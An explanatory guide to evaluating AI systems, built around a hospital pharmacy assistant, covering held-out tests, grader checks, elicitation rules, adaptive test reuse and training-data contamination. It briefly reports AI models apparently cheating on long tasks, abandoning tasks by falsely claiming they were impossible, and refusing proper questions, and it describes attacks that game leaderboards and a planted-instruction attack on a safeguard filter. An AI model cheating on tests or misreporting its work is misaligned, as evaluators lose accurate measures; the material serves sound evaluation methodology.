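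Some teams split by date instead, developing on older material and testing on newer. The pharmacy team might tune on leaflets published before July 2026 and test on later ones. This imitates real use, where people build a system on past material and apply it to new material. The model is also less likely to have trained on recent text. Teams that split by date still need to keep related examples together. A revised leaflet repeats most of the old one, so revisions should stay with the original. Newer drugs may also have more complicated doses, so a lower test score could come from harder leaflets rather than a weakness in the development work.

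### When the final test should differ from the development set

Dividing the leaflets at random gives two sets from the same population, so a drop in the score is easier to explain. Suppose the assistant scores 94% on the tuning set, 90% on the final test, and 81% on 200 extra questions from a hospital in another region. The drop from 94% to 90% comes from fitting the tuning items too closely, from chance, or from both. The drop from 90% to 81% probably comes from a difference at the new hospital, such as its abbreviations, since the team had worked on neither the final test nor the extra questions. If the team had tested only on the new hospital's questions, it would have seen a 13-point drop and could not have separated these causes.

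The second test is worthwhile if the hospital group plans to use the assistant in places that the development questions don't represent. Pagadala's study of early stopping shows that a method can stay within its accuracy limit on a test from the same population as the development questions but exceed it elsewhere. The rule for choosing settings allowed an accuracy loss of at most one percentage point. On the sealed questions, which came from benchmarks used in development, every method's measured loss stayed within that limit. Pagadala also tried two benchmarks not used in development. On one, a set of questions about social situations, the trained method stopped too early on most questions and lost 3.26 points. The model's built-in method stayed within the limit.

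A change of language can lower scores more. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, a classifier that learned from emojis for one language and was tested on another scored 0.252 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. More than 99.7% of the emojis were familiar, but the models used them for different emotions. A pharmacy assistant tuned only on English questions might recognise every drug name in a Spanish question and still misunderstand it.

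The same issue arises in tests of safeguards, because attackers may use tricks that the developers didn't practise against. If the team tunes a filter against users who pretend to be doctors and users who hide a request inside a story, testing it on more examples of those two tricks will show only how well it handles them. The team should keep at least one whole type of attack, such as false instructions planted in a leaflet, for the final test. It should report the score for that type separately, as with the new hospital, because an average would depend on how many questions of each type the team wrote.

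### The development loop

A developer starts with the four exploratory questions. They read the assistant's full replies, including its searches and the passages it opened, and check that the equipment works. The team then moves to the tuning set and repeats a cycle: run the items, read the failures, change one thing, run the items again and log the result.

A team can start with far fewer than 896 questions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A small set is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects, but a more mature system needs more and harder tasks. Anthropic also advises testing cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. After the pharmacy team tells the assistant to check kidney function, for example, the assistant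 might start asking about it for every drug. The tuning set therefore needs questions about drugs for which kidney function is irrelevant.

Part of the log might look like this:

| Attempt | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Correct of 896 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | None; repeat of attempt 16 | 9 | 8 | 725 | Use as baseline |
| 18 | Add kidney instruction | 41 | 12 | 754 | Keep; read the 12 |
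| 19 | Search returns five passages, not three | 14 | 15 | 753 | Reject |

Attempt 17 was a repeat with no changes, yet 17 answers flipped. NAAIMES warns that a model's output can vary even when evaluators set randomness to zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. Without the repeat, a developer might see 14 wrong answers become right in attempt 19 and think the extra passages had helped. Changing one thing at a time is slow, but if the team had made both changes together, it would have seen a net gain of 28 and kept a search setting that didn't help.

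The team chooses everything adjustable in this loop, including numerical thresholds. For example, the assistant might decline to answer when its confidence falls below some level, and the team can use the tuning set to count how many wrong doses each level prevents and how many good answers it withholds. If the team also wants to train a small model, such as one that chooses the right leaflet, it should divide the tuning set again by leaflet, so that it doesn't test the small model on leaflets used to train it.

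Anthropic recommends that once the assistant reliably handles a type of question, developers move those tasks into a regression suite, which they rerun after each change and which the assistant should pass nearly every time. Anthropic's guide covers improving products and catching new faults, but does not discuss a held-out final test. A team that followed only that guide would learn a lot about its assistant's failures, but its best score would come from questions it had used to improve the assistant.

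When further changes stop helping, the team freezes the system and the grader, and allows no more changes before the final test.

### Checking the grader

The pharmacy team's grader is a language model with a rubric, and the team tunes it in the same loop. Anthropic suggests letting such a grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate grader for each aspect of an answer. A task should also be clear enough that two experts would independently give the same verdict. A developer who improves the rubric by reading the grader's mistakes is still fitting the rubric to those answers, so the developer needs to check the grader on answers that weren't used to write the rubric.

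*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking the grader against human labels on a sample from every category of verdict, including cases the grader didn't flag. It also recommends hiding the grader's verdicts from the people who label the sample. Anyone who changes the model behind the grader should repeat the check.

Suppose the grader accepts 806 of the 896 tuning answers and rejects 90. A random sample of 120 would contain only about 12 rejections, so the team has pharmacists mark 60 accepted and 60 rejected answers. They find that 2 of the accepted answers are wrong and 6 of the rejected ones are right. Because the team sampled rejections far more heavily, it has to scale the two groups separately, which gives about 27 wrong answers among the 806 accepted and 9 right ones among the 90 rejected. The assistant's true score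 is then closer to 788 of 896, or 88%, than to the grader's 90%.

Dubois and colleagues built a grader to detect when models refused cybersecurity tasks. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they used a language model, which agreed with human labels 99.0% of the time across four categories. In the results, they found that some models abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible. They widened a category to include this behaviour and compared the new version with the same human-labelled set. The change was sensible, but they had now used those labels to design the grader, so an independent measure of the new version's accuracy would need new labels.

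### Elicitation and the failures of a weak set-up

The loop has another purpose when evaluators want to know what a model can do at all. They work on prompts, tools and settings to bring out its abilities, which is called elicitation. If they do this badly, they may underestimate a dangerous ability.

METR's elicitation guidelines of March 2024 are the origin of the usual rule about which failures evaluators may repair. METR wanted to estimate what other people could get out of a model with a moderate amount of further work, without doing all that work itself. It sorted failures by how easily someone could fix them:

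- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on almost any task. A program might cut off the end of the instructions, or the model might refuse a request that a little extra training would make it accept.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- A trade-off has an easy fix on one task that may cause trouble on another. A model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of its allowance of text.

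On the development set, evaluators fix all the spurious failures they find. They also work on other failures until they have dealt with every major type, or with the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. On the final test, they may still repair spurious failures by rerunning the task, patching the problem and continuing, or counting the run as a success, but they leave real failures in the results. They can either repair trade-offs wherever they appear, or fix what they can on the development set and leave the rest as they are.

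Evaluators could disagree about how to apply these categories, so METR added tests and safeguards. A spurious failure of behaviour should be one that an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct, and it should recur in the same direction. Evaluators explain every failed run, and a third party can check the explanations against the transcripts. A development score far above the test score suggests that the set-up fits the development tasks too closely. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the categories were distinct.

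The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* focuses on experimental design. In its checklist, the Institute asks researchers to set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and guard against leaks between development and test material while allowing for differences between the two. It also asks them to report changes that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them, and to fix glaring failures before drawing conclusions. The Institute cites research in which elicitation improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It says that norms for the more intuitive parts of elicitation are still developing.

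An outside evaluator may also know less than the developer about how to get the best performance from a model. In a later report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its assessment partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and expected capabilities.

### Which failures may be repaired during the final test

METR's rule needs adapting for the hospital, which wants to know what its pharmacists will actually receive. METR counts a refusal as spurious because someone else could train it away. If the pharmacy assistant refuses to state an antibiotic dose, the pharmacist has no answer, so the failure stands. The team may repair the test's equipment but not the assistant:

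| What happens in the final test | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The testing software crashes partway through | Fix it and rerun the affected questions |
| The grader rejects "half a gram" for "500 mg" | Fix it and regrade all 300 saved answers |
| The answer key contradicts the leaflet | Correct the key and regrade the item |
| The assistant's search tool cannot read a table | Stands |
| The assistant finds the right table and misreads it | Stands |
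| The assistant refuses a proper question | Stands |
| The model's supplier is briefly unavailable | Stands if pharmacists would meet the same outages; otherwise rerun |

The search tool is part of what the hospital is buying, even though it may look like broken equipment. METR reached a similar view of a browsing tool that can't display a particular web page. It treats this as poor performance by the system rather than a bug, since evaluators could easily overfit by adding special code for that one page.

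Equipment faults can have a large effect on scores. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. The grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after repairs and a move to a less restrictive set-up. Anthropic gives no separate figure for the new set-up, so the repairs may not account for the whole gain.

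A team that looks for grading errors only among the answers marked wrong will nearly always raise its score. Suppose the pharmacy assistant gets 270 of 300, and a review of the 30 failures finds six that the grader should have accepted. The score rises to 276, or 92%. But if the grader also accepted six wrong doses among the 270, the correct total is still 270. The team should regrade every answer and have pharmacists check a sample of the passes as well.

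METR is more cautious about correcting undeserved successes than undeserved failures, because it was worried about developers who want a dangerous ability to look weak. It recommends changing and rerunning a task that looked too easy only if the code clearly departs from the task's specification, or if people who repeat the task find it much easier than before. The hospital's supplier wants a high score instead, so the hospital should be strictest about repairs that raise the score.

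Before the test begins, whoever runs it should write down the permitted repairs and name the person who will decide doubtful cases. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon, which is the time a human needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted apparent cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure. Because a scoring rule can change the result this much, evaluators should choose it before they see which result it gives.

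The pharmacy team should report the score before and after repairs, with the number of questions it reran or regraded. If the final test shows that the search tool's trouble with tables could lead to a dangerous dose, the developers should fix the tool. The hospital will then need questions from new leaflets to measure the improved assistant.

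## Why a test loses value when it guides choices

Suppose the pharmacy team finishes development with twenty versions of its prompt. It scores all twenty on the 300 final questions, keeps the best, and reports that prompt's score. That score is probably too high, even though nobody has read any of the questions or trained on the answers.

### The best of twenty

If all twenty prompts would answer 90% of new questions correctly, their scores on 300 questions would still vary by chance around 90%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, and the team keeps the prompt with the highest score. If the twenty chance errors were independent, that score would average 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the team would report about 93.2% for an assistant that is right 90% of the time. A single prompt's score can also be off by three points, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high.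 With a hundred prompts, the highest score would average a little over 94%.

In practice the errors are correlated, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions. If the 75 leaflets happen to include many confusing tables, every prompt scores low, and choosing the highest-scoring prompt doesn't benefit from luck that they all share. When every pair of scores has correlation r, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75 it halves, to about 1.6 points. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, saw this kind of correlation in a photo-rating contest. When they repeatedly divided the test data at random, the scores of the top 50 entries mostly rose and fell together. They attributed this to related programs making roughly the same mistakes.

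Real differences between prompts also reduce the inflation. A prompt with a true accuracy of 94% would beat others at 88% on almost any set of 300 questions, so luck contributes little to its win. Luck matters most when the candidates are nearly equal, which is common late in development.

The team should have chosen using its 896 tuning questions. The winner's tuning score would still be inflated, by up to 1.9 points on average, but the team would not have used the final test to make the choice. Public rankings have the same problem when a company submits many private variants and publishes only the best.

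### A guarantee for models fixed in advance

A team that lists all its candidates before it sees any scores can calculate how many items it needs. Let k be the number of candidates, e the largest error the team will accept in any of their scores, and d the chance it will accept of exceeding that error. The test is large enough if

n ≥ ln(2k / d) / (2e²),

where n is the number of items and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula rearranges a bound that Blum and Hardt give, and it has two ingredients. Hoeffding's inequality says that one model's score misses its true accuracy by more than e with a chance of at most 2 × exp(−2e²n). The chance that at least one of k scores misses by that much can't be more than k times as large, however strongly the scores are correlated.

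With e = 0.02 and d = 0.05, a test needs about 4,600 items for one model, 8,400 for twenty and 13,200 for a thousand. Each thousandfold increase in k adds about 8,600 items, so a test for a million models would need fewer than 22,000.

The bound is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the true accuracy, and adding up the chances ignores any overlap between the models' errors. The ordinary formula for a 95% interval requires only about 860 items to get within two points of a 90% score. For twenty prompts and 300 questions, the bound guarantees only that every score is within 10.6 points of its true value. It also assumes that items are independent, so the guarantee would be weaker with four questions from each leaflet.

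### When scores guide the next attempt

The guarantee requires that the candidates not depend on which questions the test contains. This condition fails under adaptive reuse, in which developers repeatedly score candidates on the same test and use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The condition can fail even if the developers never see the questions, because the scores carry information about them.

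Blum and Hardt describe an attack that raises a test score without any knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has 300 yes-or-no questions about drugs, and a developer who knows nothing about drugs submits 300 sheets of random answers. Most score close to 50%, and the best will score about 58% by luck. The developer then takes the sheets that scored above 50%, roughly half of them, and answers each question the way most of those sheets did. Each of these sheets matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines those small advantages. The combined sheet would score about 71%, but the developer would still get only 50% on new questions.

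For the guarantee to hold, k in the formula must count every sheet that the developer might have built, not just the 301 submitted. The last sheet depends on which of the first 300 scored above half, and there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. With that many candidates, a test of 300 items provides no guarantee.

Blum and Hardt proved that this attack inflates a score by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. To keep the inflation constant, the organisers would have to increase n in proportion to k.

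Organisers can do better by adding a little random noise to each score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, took this method from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any individual. The noise makes each reported score almost equally likely whether or not any particular item is in the test, so later attempts can't fit individual items closely. The number of items then needs to grow only a little faster than the square root of k. Other researchers have shown, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that no reasonably fast method can do substantially better in the worst case.

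If the number of models rises a hundredfold, the test in the example above needs about 5,800 more items when the candidates are fixed in advance. When they are chosen adaptively, it needs roughly ten times as many items if the scores are noisy and up to a hundred times as many if they are exact.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned the idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to one dataset but can use the held-out one only through Thresholdout, which compares each model's scores on the two. If the scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the score on the open dataset, so the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops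 answering. An analyst can therefore test a great many models, as long as few of them overfit.

The proof requires far more data than the pharmacy team has. The team would need about 4.5 million items, by the proof's formula, to guarantee answers within five points for twenty models with a budget of one and a 5% chance of failure. It can still follow the principle that a test should reveal as little as possible, but the guarantee won't apply to a test as small as its own.

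Contestants do sometimes use scores in the way these theories describe. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, shows entrants a public ranking based on one part of the test data and decides the winner on another part. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics contest with close to 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it led the public ranking but finished eighth.

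### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a ranking that gives such a team much less to work with. The organiser chooses a step, say two points, and treats each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the hidden items.
2. Compare the result with the best score published so far.
3. If the new result is higher by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and publish it as the new best.
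4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

On the pharmacy team's 300 questions, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Correct of 300 | Actual score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259 | 86.3% | 86% |
| 2 | 262 | 87.3% | 86% |
| 3 | 266 | 88.7% | 88% |
| 4 | 265 | 88.3% | 88% |
| 5 | 271 | 90.3% | 90% |

After the second submission, the developers know only that they haven't clearly beaten 86%. They can't tell a small gain from a large loss, so they can't combine small lucky gains.

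With a two-point step, the published score can rise at most about 50 times, however many submissions arrive. A complete record of the contest therefore only has to list which submissions raised the score, and to what. This limits the number of possible records, and so the number of models that developers could have built in response to them. The argument for models fixed in advance then applies to this larger set of possible models. The worst-case error is roughly proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. It hardly grows with the number of submissions, but organisers need about eight times as many items to halve it.

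The step is hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. In this version, a submission must beat the current best by more than one standard error of the difference between them, calculated item by item. A submission only as good as the current best would pass about 15% of the time. Blum and Hardt call this rule mainly heuristic because the usual statistics don't strictly apply once entrants adapt.

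They tested this version against their attack, using 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary ranking's error grew quickly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to the photo contest, and the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, none by a statistically significant margin. Because entrants had barely overfitted in that contest, the replay shows only that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already sound.

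An entrant with several accounts can get more information from the Ladder, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items required grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test is small, so relying on the Ladder is risky for a team with 300 questions.

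### Why heavily used tests have held up

In 2014 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle contests as clear evidence that reusing held-out data causes overfitting. Later researchers measured this overfitting and mostly found it small.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade. They took new images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, and chance could explain only about a point of this. The drops could mean that researchers had fitted their models to the old images, or that the new images were harder.

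Recht and colleagues compared many models to judge whether test reuse or harder images better explained the drop in scores. On CIFAR-10, the best models lost the least, whereas reuse should have made the newest models lose the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. The top model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a model that had scored 93.5% fell to 85.2%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the order of the models hardly changed. The researchers also reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest new images. Harder images are therefore the better explanation, although a new set of images can't rule out a small amount of overfitting.

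Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner comparison, because most of them split their test items at random into public and private sets. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). They found little sign of overfitting, and even among the top entries the effect was typically less than one percentage point. They also questioned whether limiting the reuse of tests makes results more reliable.

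Most of the exceptions had very small tests or divisions that weren't random. One contest had only 209 public and 209 private items. Another used brain recordings from seven people and divided them into public and private parts by person, so entrants could exploit differences between people. The pharmacy team's 300 questions from 75 leaflets resemble these exceptions more than a contest with tens of thousands of images, so the general finding gives the team limited reassurance.

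Ordinary research may cause so little damage for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder's rules. Models in the same field also tend to make the same mistakes, so which one scores highest depends less on luck.

Another explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test was created and has just woken up, and ask how much information this expert would need to rebuild the model. If a few lines are enough, the model can't contain much information about particular test items. The reasoning is the same as for models fixed in advance, with k now the number of possible descriptions of that length. Arora and Zhang found that their estimate gives useful limits in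 many modern settings, whereas the best general limits for adaptive reuse can become practically worthless once the number of models reaches the square of the number of items.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the idea with AI agents, which, unlike human researchers, can start again with no memory. One agent made up to several hundred attempts to improve a model and saw the model's score on a validation set after each one. A second agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent received only that summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases across eight datasets, it came within 5% of the first agent's result or beat it. In a separate experiment, agents told only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best did as well as agents given full scores.

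They then tried to make the explanation fail by giving agents direct access to the validation items and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result became more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. A fresh agent working from a short summary failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64.

This is good evidence about how agents behave, but the formal guarantee is much weaker. With 50,000 possible tokens, a 32-token summary and 5,000 test items, the guarantee is only that the rebuilt model's score is within about 19 points of the truth. It also doesn't directly cover the first agent's own model. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that agents might have memorised some validation data during pretraining, which would give them information that the experiment doesn't control.

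The pharmacy team can use the idea as an informal check. If a colleague can reproduce most of an improvement from a sentence or two, it probably isn't the result of overfitting to the test. "Always look up creatinine clearance before stating a dose" is short and should help with new leaflets, but a page of exceptions for particular drugs could contain the answers to particular test questions.

### More scores give more ways to overfit

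Much of this reassurance comes from contests that rank entrants by one number. Language-model benchmarks usually report a score for each of several tasks, and users can weight the tasks as they like. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, showed in September that reporting results this way can remove much of the protection. Under the Ladder, only a new overall record reveals anything. With many tasks, far more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each reveals something new. For a fixed number of tasks, the number of items required still grows only with log k. But if the number of tasks also grows in proportion to log k, which is slow growth, the number of items required rises to the order of √k, as in the general worst case.

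Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose two models with different strengths and created thousands of "routers", each of which used a random rule to send each question to one of the two models. They submitted the routers, kept the ones that received favourable feedback, and combined them by majority vote into a final router. This method adapts Blum and Hardt's attack to language models. They ranked the final router against the benchmark's real models on the reused questions and on held-out questions from the same tasks, and counted it as a false winner if it came first only on the reused questions.

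They compared two kinds of feedback, both limited. With a single score, the attacker saw only new overall records. With per-task feedback, the attacker saw a router's task scores unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. They ran 250 trials on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Routers submitted | False winners, per-task feedback | False winners, single score |
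|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | 95% | 49% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial. Requiring a clear improvement before releasing a score reduced the false-winner rates. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin lowered them to 67% with per-task feedback and 8% with a single score. However, larger margins can also hide real improvements.

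These were deliberate attacks, and no ordinary developer submits 32,768 random routers, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary work overfits. Allouah and Duchi explicitly leave that question open. But their results mean we can't assume that good experience with single-score contests will carry over to a benchmark with ten task scores, particularly when companies have a commercial reason to rank first.

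### Tuning every model on the test

If everyone reuses the test in the same way, the comparison between models may still be valid even though the scores are too high. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) examined this in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks, two of image or signal recognition and three of language. On each benchmark they used eight model designs, and for each design they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They then chose the best combination using either a validation set or the test set itself. They ran the whole process 30 times, dividing the data differently each time.

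Choosing on the test set raised every design's average score, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a much smaller dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the increase was smaller than the normal variation between repeats. When the researchers tuned every design on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one neighbouring pair below the top design swapped places.

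Tuning only one design on the test set gave it an unfair advantage. When the researchers did this for each design in turn, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. Researchers should therefore compare a test-tuned model only with other test-tuned models, and should say when they have tuned on the test set.

The researchers drew the 30 combinations at random, without using earlier scores. The experiment therefore measures how much luck helps when someone picks the best result from a fixed list, as with the twenty prompts. It doesn't measure adaptive reuse, where someone studies each score before choosing the next setting, which might inflate the results more. Fregonara and colleagues name this as a limitation, and they don't recommend tuning on the test set.

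Suppose the pharmacy team tested three suppliers' models on one set of questions, trying the same twenty prompts with each model. It would probably still identify the best supplier. But the hospital also needs to know how often the assistant will be wrong, and the winner's score would make errors look rarer than they are.

### Rules for a small test

Before using the final test, the team should decide how many times it may do so. Once is best, but a project may need a second chance. Suppose the team allows three attempts and sets a passing score in advance. After each attempt, the person who keeps the test says only "pass" or "fail", and the team stops at the first pass.

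This arrangement prevents most of the harm from adaptive reuse. The team can reach a second look only after one fail and a third only after two, so the test's answers can lead to at most three different systems. The correction for three models fixed in advance is then enough, provided that nothing else about the test reaches the developers. The keeper can release the exact score after the last look, with a 95% interval of about 4.1 points on either side instead of 3.4. Dividing the 300 questions into three separate tests of 100 would give about 5.9 points. (None of these figures allows for the grouping of questions by leaflet.)

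Reporting rounded scores is a poor substitute for reporting only a pass or a fail. Blum and Hardt's attack still works when the rounding error is as large as 1/√n, which is 5.8 percentage points for 300 questions, so rounding to whole percentages would hide very little from a determined developer. The keeper should also withhold separate scores for each type of drug until the final evaluation, because each extra score gives the developers something else to fit.

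The team should retire the test when it has used all its looks, or earlier if a developer reads any of the failed questions or someone uses the exact scores to choose between systems. The team can then add the retired questions to the tuning set. If a look reveals a dangerous dose, the keeper should tell the developers immediately and retire the test, even if two looks remain.

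## How test answers reach models

Developers who reuse a test learn about its questions slowly, through scores. A model can also get the answers directly, and its developers may not notice. If a member of the pharmacy team put the answer key on a public website for a colleague to download, the assistant's search tool might find the page the next morning, and the supplier might train next year's model on a copy. Both would be contamination, but the team would need different precautions against each.

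### Five routes

| Route | How it might happen to the pharmacy set | Possible with a brand-new item? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in training data | The supplier trains a model on a web page that contains the answer key | Only if the answer was public before the item existed |
| Paraphrases in training data | A student's blog rewords twenty of the questions and answers them | Only if the answer was public before the item existed |
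| Later knowledge in training data | An item asks the assistant to spot an error in a leaflet, and the manufacturer then publishes a correction | No |
| Answers found online during the test | The search tool opens the page with the answer key | Yes, if the answer is online |
| Answers left in the test environment | Someone saves the key in the folder of leaflets that the assistant searches | Yes |

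Copies, paraphrases and later knowledge reach a model through training, so whether it could have learned them depends on its training cutoff, the date of the newest text it learned from. If the answer key went online in July, a model with a May cutoff can't have learned it, but a replacement released in December might have. The team could then run the same questions under the same protocol and get a sound score for the first model and an inflated one for the second. The team should therefore record the model's cutoff with every run.

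An agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) can find test answers online or in the test environment without having trained on them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that this can happen even when the test items are newer than the model. A page of answers that search tools can find this year may also be in training data next year.

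The answers to new test questions can already be public. SWE-bench takes its coding tasks from problems that open-source projects had already fixed in public, so a model could have trained on the solutions before the benchmark existed. The pharmacy team's assistant is supposed to know the leaflets, so the team only has to protect its own questions, answer key and records.

### What OpenAI's memorization probe found

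In February 2026, OpenAI tested how much GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised of SWE-bench Verified, whose faulty tests it criticised in the same report. It used a fourth model, GPT-5, to probe them about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, its description, the human programmers' patch and the hidden tests. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI's researchers manually reviewed the strong cases they published.

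All three models could reproduce the original patch or verbatim details of the task description for some tasks. Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the description and the patch, including the exact line numbers of the change. It could hardly have produced these details without training on the fix.

GPT-5.2 was given an identifier and part of a description, and recalled the exact condition that the fix had added to Django, a widely used web framework. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but the model put the condition a few lines too early, where it would reject some valid logins. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. That comment was in the project's public code until the fix deleted it, so the model could have learned it without seeing the fix.

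The probe shows that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected or compare scores with and without them. A model that recalls a patch after 15 turns of questioning may not use it when simply asked to fix the code. The probe could also miss exposure, because training on a task may help a model solve it even if the model doesn't recite the solution.

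OpenAI has some evidence that exposure helps. The hidden tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1, which appears in the project's release notes. The task starts from code that predates that release, so the model had knowledge from after the task's starting point. This case also suggests that exposure matters most on faulty tasks, where a programmer who had only the description would probably fail.

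OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model there produced a complete patch word for word.

### How many points exposure adds

The effect on a score depends on how many items leaked and on how well the model would have done without the leak:

inflation = c × (a₁ − a₀),

where c is the share of items exposed, a₁ is the model's accuracy on those items after exposure, and a₀ is what its accuracy on the same items would have been without it. Suppose 30 of the 300 final pharmacy questions leak and a model that has seen them answers all 30 correctly. A model that would have scored 90% on them gains one point overall. A model that would have scored 60% gains four, so an equal leak brings the weaker model closer to the stronger one.

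Evaluators can usually estimate c, or at least limit it, but a₀ is harder to determine. For example, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some of the answers had leaked online and had probably entered the training data. To estimate how many the model might have memorized, Anthropic ran it again without tools or extended reasoning, and the score was 24.0%. Some of those correct answers came at the end of long replies in which the model worked the answer out from general knowledge. In replies of up to 5,000 tokens, 15.1% of the answers were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorization.

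Even if the model had memorized 15.1% of the questions, its score with search tools would be inflated by less than 15 points, because it could have found many of those answers anyway. If it would have found 80% of them, the inflation would be 0.151 × 0.2, or about three points. But the 80% is a guess, and nobody can now test how this model would have performed without the leak.

When Anthropic tested models on three versions of SWE-bench, it excluded the tasks whose answers looked memorized. Another model compared each tested model's patch with the human programmers' patch and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorized the answer, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic dropped the task for all the models.

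This removed 8 to 15% of each benchmark at a deliberately strict setting. Before the removal, the new model led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on SWE-Bench Pro. Its lead shrank by no more than 3.5 points on any benchmark, and Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement.

That seems right for the comparison between the two models, though Anthropic was judging its own product. The absolute scores are less certain. When Anthropic put the flagged tasks back, the older models' scores fell while the new model's stayed about level. Anthropic says this is consistent with the new model having memorized some difficult tasks that the older ones couldn't solve. The check also relies on visible copying, so it would miss a memorized solution that the model rewrote in its own style.

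### When training catches up with a task

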